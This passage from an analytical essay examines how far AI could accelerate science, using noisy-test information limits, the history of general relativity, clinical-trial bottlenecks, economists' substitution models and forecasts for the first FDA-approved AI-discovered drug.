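Noise makes every test less informative. If a yes/no test gives the wrong answer with probability e, it provides at most

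1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information. Since choosing among 1,024 hypotheses takes 10 bits, the minimum number of tests rises quickly.

| Yes/no test | Bits per test | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 19 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.12 | about 85 |
| Wrong half the time | 0 | No number is enough |

A better reasoner might find the source of the noise and remove it, but until then has to repeat the tests like everyone else.

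Collecting more of the same data doesn't help with confounding, in which something else produces the same pattern as the supposed cause. A million more patients in the studies that linked HDL cholesterol to fewer heart attacks would not have shown whether HDL prevents them or is just a sign of good health, since both explanations predict the link.

The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. The ten tests might then still point to one of the 1,024, and the researchers would be confident in a wrong answer. A smarter reasoner has an advantage because it can think of more possibilities, and considering a million hypotheses instead of 1,024 requires only about twice as many ideal tests. But someone still has to check the selected hypothesis on new cases, since no reasoner can be sure that its list is complete.

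Medical experiments are often far from ideal. If 58% of drugs pass phase III, learning whether one has passed takes years of work and provides just under one bit of information. Trials also collect blood tests, scans and medical histories, from which AI could learn much more, such as which patients benefit. These findings are more vulnerable to chance and confounding than the main comparison, so researchers would often need another trial to confirm them.

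### What the 1919 eclipse added

General relativity is the critics' best example of what reasoning can do without new data. Einstein began in 1907 with the observation that all objects fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Physicists had already confirmed this to better than one part in ten million. He also used geometry that Bernhard Riemann had invented in the 1850s and his own 1905 theory of space and time, which built on experiments with light and electricity. Turning these into a finished theory took eight years, mostly of thinking.

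He did check it against data. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun gradually shifts, and other planets could not account for 43 arcseconds of the shift per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Urbain Le Verrier had found most of this discrepancy in 1859. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 gave only 18 arcseconds. The final version, from November 1915, gives an extra shift per orbit of

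Δφ = 6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e its eccentricity, or how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury this is about 0.104 arcseconds. With 415 orbits per century, it adds up to 43.

Every quantity in the formula was already known, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. A rival theory that was equally likely to give any value from 0 to 100 arcseconds would have had a 2% chance of coming within one arcsecond of 43, so the match favours Einstein's theory by about 50 to 1. The supplement is right that old data can count as much as new. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit had been known for 56 years before Einstein explained it.

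But rival explanations also fitted Mercury's motion. In 1906, Hugo von Seeliger had proposed that dust near the Sun was pulling on the planet, and he could choose the amount of dust to match the observations. Astronomers needed a different measurement to distinguish between these explanations. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory predicted 0.87 arcseconds if gravity pulls on light as it does on matter, and no bending if it doesn't.

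In May 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun. The team on the island of Príncipe measured 1.61 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.30, meaning that about half of such measurements should fall within 0.30 of the truth. This favours Einstein's value over the Newtonian 0.87 by only about 4 to 1. The best telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12. Taken literally, that favours Einstein by about a hundred million to one. But a second telescope at Sobral gave around 0.9, close to the Newtonian value. Its images were blurred, probably because the Sun had heated a mirror, and the astronomers gave them little weight. When others remeasured those plates with better equipment in 1979, they got 1.55.

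So the eclipse provided useful but imperfect evidence about something Mercury's orbit couldn't test. It came three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory, not eight as the supplement says. The eight years count from 1911, when he predicted a deflection of about 0.87 arcseconds, half the correct value. German astronomers travelled to Crimea in 1914 to check that prediction, but war broke out and the Russians detained them. If they had succeeded, they would probably have shown that his prediction was wrong. Einstein found the mistake without their data, by finishing the theory.

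The supplement argues that waiting for the eclipse did not delay any real progress. That seems right, since no technology of the time depended on general relativity. The supplement adds that a more capable civilisation could have tested the theory faster, for example by comparing clocks on satellites. But that test would have required spaceflight, which nobody had in 1915.

Gravity is also unusually well suited to pure thought. Astronomers noticed the unexplained 43 arcseconds, less than 1% of the total shift seen from Earth, because they could calculate everything else so precisely. Nobody can calculate a patient's blood pressure or rate of bone loss that well, so a small discrepancy in a clinical trial rarely points to one explanation.

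## How much acceleration the slow steps allow

How much AI can speed up a field depends on which step is slow, why it is slow, and whether researchers can run many copies of it at once.

| Case | Slow step | What makes it slow | Can it run in parallel? | What has shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Recruiting patients and treating each for a year | Biology, few trial sites | Yes, in more hospitals | Skipping phase IIb |
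| COVID-19 vaccines | Two months of safety follow-up | Biology, rules | Yes, but each volunteer needs the two months | Overlapping the phases |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Waiting for fractures | Biology | Yes | Measuring bone density instead |
| Heart drugs | Counting heart attacks and deaths | Biology, missing data on side effects | Yes | Nothing reliable yet |
| Treatments without a conventional phase III trial | Proving benefit in a large group | Rules, too few patients | Hardly, for rare diseases | Comparison with past patients, laboratory tests |
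| AlphaFold | Growing crystals and measuring them | Biology, equipment | Yes | Prediction from earlier measurements |
| A-Lab | Heating powders and checking the products | Equipment | Yes, except for dependent runs | Robots that work at night, fewer failed recipes |
| Mathematics and particle physics | Checking proofs; building colliders and recording collisions | Human reading; equipment and data | Proofs yes, colliders hardly | Proof-checking software, better analysis |

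In most of these cases, money and robots can raise throughput fairly easily, but cutting latency is harder. A furnace run or a two-month safety follow-up takes just as long however many others run in parallel. Event-driven trials are a partial exception, because they end sooner with more participants.

The largest reductions in waiting time came from replacing a slow measurement with a quick one. AlphaFold and bone density could serve as quick substitutes only after decades of slow results. Proof-checking software didn't need such results, because mathematicians agree beforehand on what counts as a valid step.

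The cases also differ in how much of the delay is due to biology. Rentosertib's treatment periods add up to about 15 months of an eleven-year project, so better organisation could save years. In a trial that counts hip fractures, nearly all the time is spent waiting for fractures to occur. Regulators decided quickly in the urgent cases, taking a week for KJ's gene editor and 18 days for Moderna's vaccine. Gathering the evidence that the rules require adds more delay than waiting for officials to review it.

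### A calculation for medicine

Suppose finding a drug candidate takes five years, and trials and review take another eight. Eight years is slightly optimistic, since BIO's average is 10.5 years and Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) puts the trials at about a decade.

If AI cuts discovery to six months, the time from idea to approval falls from 13 years to 8.5, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even instant discovery would leave eight years, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The speed-up from instant discovery would be slightly less than 1.5 times if we used BIO's figure instead of eight years.

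The consultancy BCG (2025) reports that AI has already shortened discovery by 20% to 45% and sped up trials by 10% to 20%. Those reductions would cut the 13 years to between 9.2 and 11.2 years, a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 times. BCG chose these examples and sells advice on using AI, so typical gains are probably smaller.

Throughput is calculated differently. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. If one candidate in ten succeeds, companies have to start trials on about 500 a year. Suppose AI immediately improves the supply of candidates, but trials and review still take eight years.

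| Change in the candidates entering trials | Approvals per year from year nine | Approvals in the first ten years | Years needed at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| Success rate rises from 10% to 50% | 250 | 900 | 18 |
| Ten times as many candidates | 500 | 1,400 | 28 |
| Both | 2,500 | 5,400 | 108 |

The number of approvals stays the same for the first eight years, because the drugs approved in that time entered trials before the supply improved. It takes both changes together to get a century's worth of approvals within a decade, and over 90% of them would come in the last two years. If trials and review also took four years instead of eight, the decade's total would exceed 15,000 approvals.

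Nearly every approved drug needs a successful phase III programme, so 2,500 approvals a year would require at least 2,500 programmes. At BIO's success rates, 500 candidates now lead to about 75 phase III programmes. Even the higher success rate alone would require more than three times as many, because drugs that used to fail early would go on to the largest trials.

Better drugs could make each trial smaller. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs 16/d² patients per group, where d is the standardised effect size, so doubling the effect size cuts the number of patients to a quarter. Running 33 times as many phase III programmes would then take about eight times as many patients.

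Many diseases have enough patients to run several trials at once. The rentosertib trial needs 320 people, and over 90,000 develop IPF in China each year, so ten such trials at once would need only a small share of them. But at the planned rate of recruitment, ten trials would need 470 hospitals, compared with 47 for one. Very rare diseases have too few patients to run so many trials at once.

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, mostly for trials, including failed ones. At that price, 500 approvals a year would cost $1.3 trillion. A higher success rate would reduce the cost per drug because companies would pay for fewer failures.

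Counting approvals also overstates progress where one discovery depends on another. The 5,000 drugs approved in years nine and ten would all have entered trials within the first two years, before anyone knew how the others had done in phase III. In a normal century of medicine, researchers learn from many successive rounds of trials. For example, they turned to HDL after many people taking statins still had heart attacks, then tried other approaches when HDL drugs failed.

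If each round of attempts to treat a disease depends on the results of the last, a decade has room for one eight-year round or ten one-year rounds. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, whether companies make them at the same time or one after another. But ten drugs tested at the same time against the same wrong target will all fail, whereas a team making successive attempts can change the target after the first failure.

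Researchers can learn from a trial before a drug is approved, so the useful round is often shorter than eight years. If design had been instant, Insilico would have waited three and a half years instead of five for its first sign of benefit. At that pace, almost three such rounds would fit in a decade instead of two.

### Thinking and experiments as inputs

Economists treat the problem as one of combining inputs. A common formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

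Y = (a · T^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is research output, T is the amount of thinking, E is the number of experiments, and a is the weight on thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Give both inputs equal weight and start each at 1. With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

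Y = 1 / (0.5/T + 0.5/E)

As thinking increases without limit, the first term approaches zero, so output at most doubles. This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking as the half of the work that speeds up. With σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = T^0.5 · E^0.5, and a hundredfold increase in thinking raises output tenfold.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
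|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Thinking alone could speed up research tenfold only if σ were at least 0.77. Whether a scientific explosion is possible without more experiments therefore depends on small differences in σ.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies a similar formula to all the tasks that make up research. About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If that third of the inputs became infinitely productive and σ were 0.5, research would run 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounted for only half of that third, and the rest went on things like microscopes, materials and buildings, research would run 1.44 times as fast.

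These gains are larger than the simple formula would give, because Jones assumes laboratories can move the money they save to the tasks that are still slow. Moving money would also increase the gain in the example with two inputs. If half the budget had gone to thinking and thinking became free, a laboratory could afford twice as many experiments, and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold.

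AI could also take over tasks that people now do. In Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up requires automating slightly more than half of these tasks, even if AI is infinitely productive at them. If AI does 80% of the tasks, it only needs to become ten times as productive. Jones therefore expects superintelligence to multiply progress in pure mathematics but perhaps to speed up drug development only modestly.

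There is little evidence for σ = 0.5. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated roughly this value for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by comparing research teams made up of different people. Their estimate therefore measures how well a strong colleague can make up for a weak one, which may differ greatly from how well thinking can make up for a missing experiment. Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute statistical calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is better evidence that extreme gains at one task do little by themselves, but it doesn't give a value for σ.

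Another chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *AI in Science* (2026), uses a different formula:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

The productivity of science, ω, is the product of productivity in generating questions (α), ideas (β) and designs (γ), and in testing (δ). Improving any one factor raises ω in proportion, which seems to favour AI, but the gain from better design is limited because γ is the probability that a tested design works and can't exceed 1. If one design in ten works today, perfect design would give ten times as many successes per test, so a hundredfold improvement is impossible. Any further gain from design and testing would have to come from δ, the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

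Agrawal and colleagues expect robots to raise δ, but they also name clinical trials as a likely bottleneck. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that in software, by contrast, testing is digital too, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, and Tonetti extend the argument to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call tasks "weak links" when a shortage of any one of them limits total output. They take cognitive tasks to be a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of them would then raise GDP by less than a fifth with their preferred σ of 0.3, or by half with σ = 0.5.

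They also find that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had. This suggests that in science, automating more kinds of experiment matters more than getting even better at thinking.

The historical figures are uncertain, however, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. Their main calculation implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

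If automation continues at its past pace, the model projects incomes in 2060 only 13% above their present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth can become explosive around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts much earlier automation and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti. The blogger thus disagrees with Jones and Tonetti partly about how soon machines will take over the weak links, not only about whether weak links matter.

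None of these models is well suited to predicting how long a result will take. They treat experiments as something a laboratory can buy more of, but doubling the budget may fund two eight-year trials instead of one without making either faster. The models are better for estimating how many results science could produce each year than for predicting when a particular patient will get a cure.

### More laboratories and new measurements

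The table of elasticities holds the number of experiments fixed, but AI could help people build more laboratories and could operate them through robots, which weakens the objection considerably. With σ = 0.5 and unlimited thinking, output is twice the number of experiments, so tenfold output needs only five times as many. Laboratory capacity could grow that much in a decade at 17% a year, or in a little over two years if robots could build and run new laboratories fast enough to double capacity every year.

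Growth of this sort seems feasible for the A-Lab's kind of chemistry, since it mostly takes more furnaces, robots and X-ray machines. Animal research would first need robots that can handle mice. A new collider needs a tunnel and the agreement of several governments. A clinical trial needs volunteers, and manufacturing more equipment doesn't supply them.

AI could also invent faster ways to measure things. Reading a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Over the same period, the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year only about doubled. Removing one bottleneck can leave most of the delay in place, so AI would have to invent many such methods.

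Some of them would also need slow validation, as bone density did.

The elasticity probably rises with time. In the short run, a laboratory's equipment and habits are fixed, so extra thinking adds little. Over longer periods, researchers can redesign the experiments or move tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti make a similar point about factories, where the overall elasticity between machines and workers is higher than σ once firms can change which tasks they automate. So estimates from existing research teams may be too low for a decade of reorganisation, though about right for its first year or two.

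### More papers without more progress

*Could AI slow science?*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that more research output means more progress. They note that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while measures of progress stayed flat or fell. For instance, 90% of the papers behind the Nobel Prizes of 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Scientists surveyed about prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

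Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the large number of papers is part of the problem. When there are too many papers to read, scientists fall back on famous ones and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward long publication lists, which encourages safe projects. AI makes papers easier to write, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to widening a road when a toll booth is holding up the traffic.

They also expect more mistakes. Errors in machine learning have affected over 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 found no clinically useful tool. They worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a bad theory, as when astronomers kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to preserve the theory that everything revolves around the Earth.

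The record shows that each researcher now produces less progress, but it doesn't show why. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, we would expect this decline even if extra papers did no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this as the main explanation because new fields keep opening up new easy problems. But MacAskill and Moorhouse include rising difficulty in their equation and still get centuries of progress in a decade, so the slowdown alone doesn't refute their result.

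The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, which could explain the difference in output. The 5% narrowing is also small next to the increase in papers.

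The argument applies best to fields where publication is the main test of a result. It applies less well to mathematics and drug development, where wrong proofs fail in Lean and bad drugs usually fail in trials, whoever wrote the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI could find errors and reproduce published results if journals and funders rewarded such work.

Clinical trials are a bottleneck in drug development. If AI supplied 5,000 drug candidates a year and companies could still test only 500, one year of discovery would leave a nine-year backlog. Companies would have to drop most candidates untested, and the extra supply would help patients only if AI could identify which ones were worth testing.

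In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares AI to computers, which businesses used for decades before national productivity figures showed much benefit. On this view, the gains from AI will come late, after people have reorganised their work around it.

### Forecasts for AI-discovered drugs

As of July 2026, no AI-discovered drug had FDA approval, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). Some earlier predictions were too optimistic. In a 2023 industry survey, 20% of respondents expected the first approval of a drug fully discovered and developed by AI in less than two years, while 62% expected it within five, or by 2028 (BioPharm International's *CPHI annual report predicts AI transformation of all drug development processes*). Another prediction in the survey was that more than half of the new drugs approved by 2030 would be discovered or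 developed using AI. This is easier to achieve because a drug could count even if a company used AI only for a minor step.

Bloomberg Law was still optimistic in May 2026, judging that the first approval was probably not far off.

Whether these forecasts come true may depend on what counts as AI. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in March 2027, and at BIO's average rate the drug has a 91% chance of approval. But its makers relied mainly on physical simulation. The case for calling rentosertib AI-discovered is stronger, and a drug entering phase III has, on average, about a 52% chance of approval. But rentosertib's phase III trial is in China, and approval there in 2030 would not fulfil a forecast about the FDA. A candidate that entered phase I today and moved at BIO's average pace would reach approval around 2037.

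The first approval will be weak evidence about throughput. A survey reported by Axios suggests that the number of new drug development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. At a steady 10% every three to five years, a tenfold increase would take 70 to 120 years.
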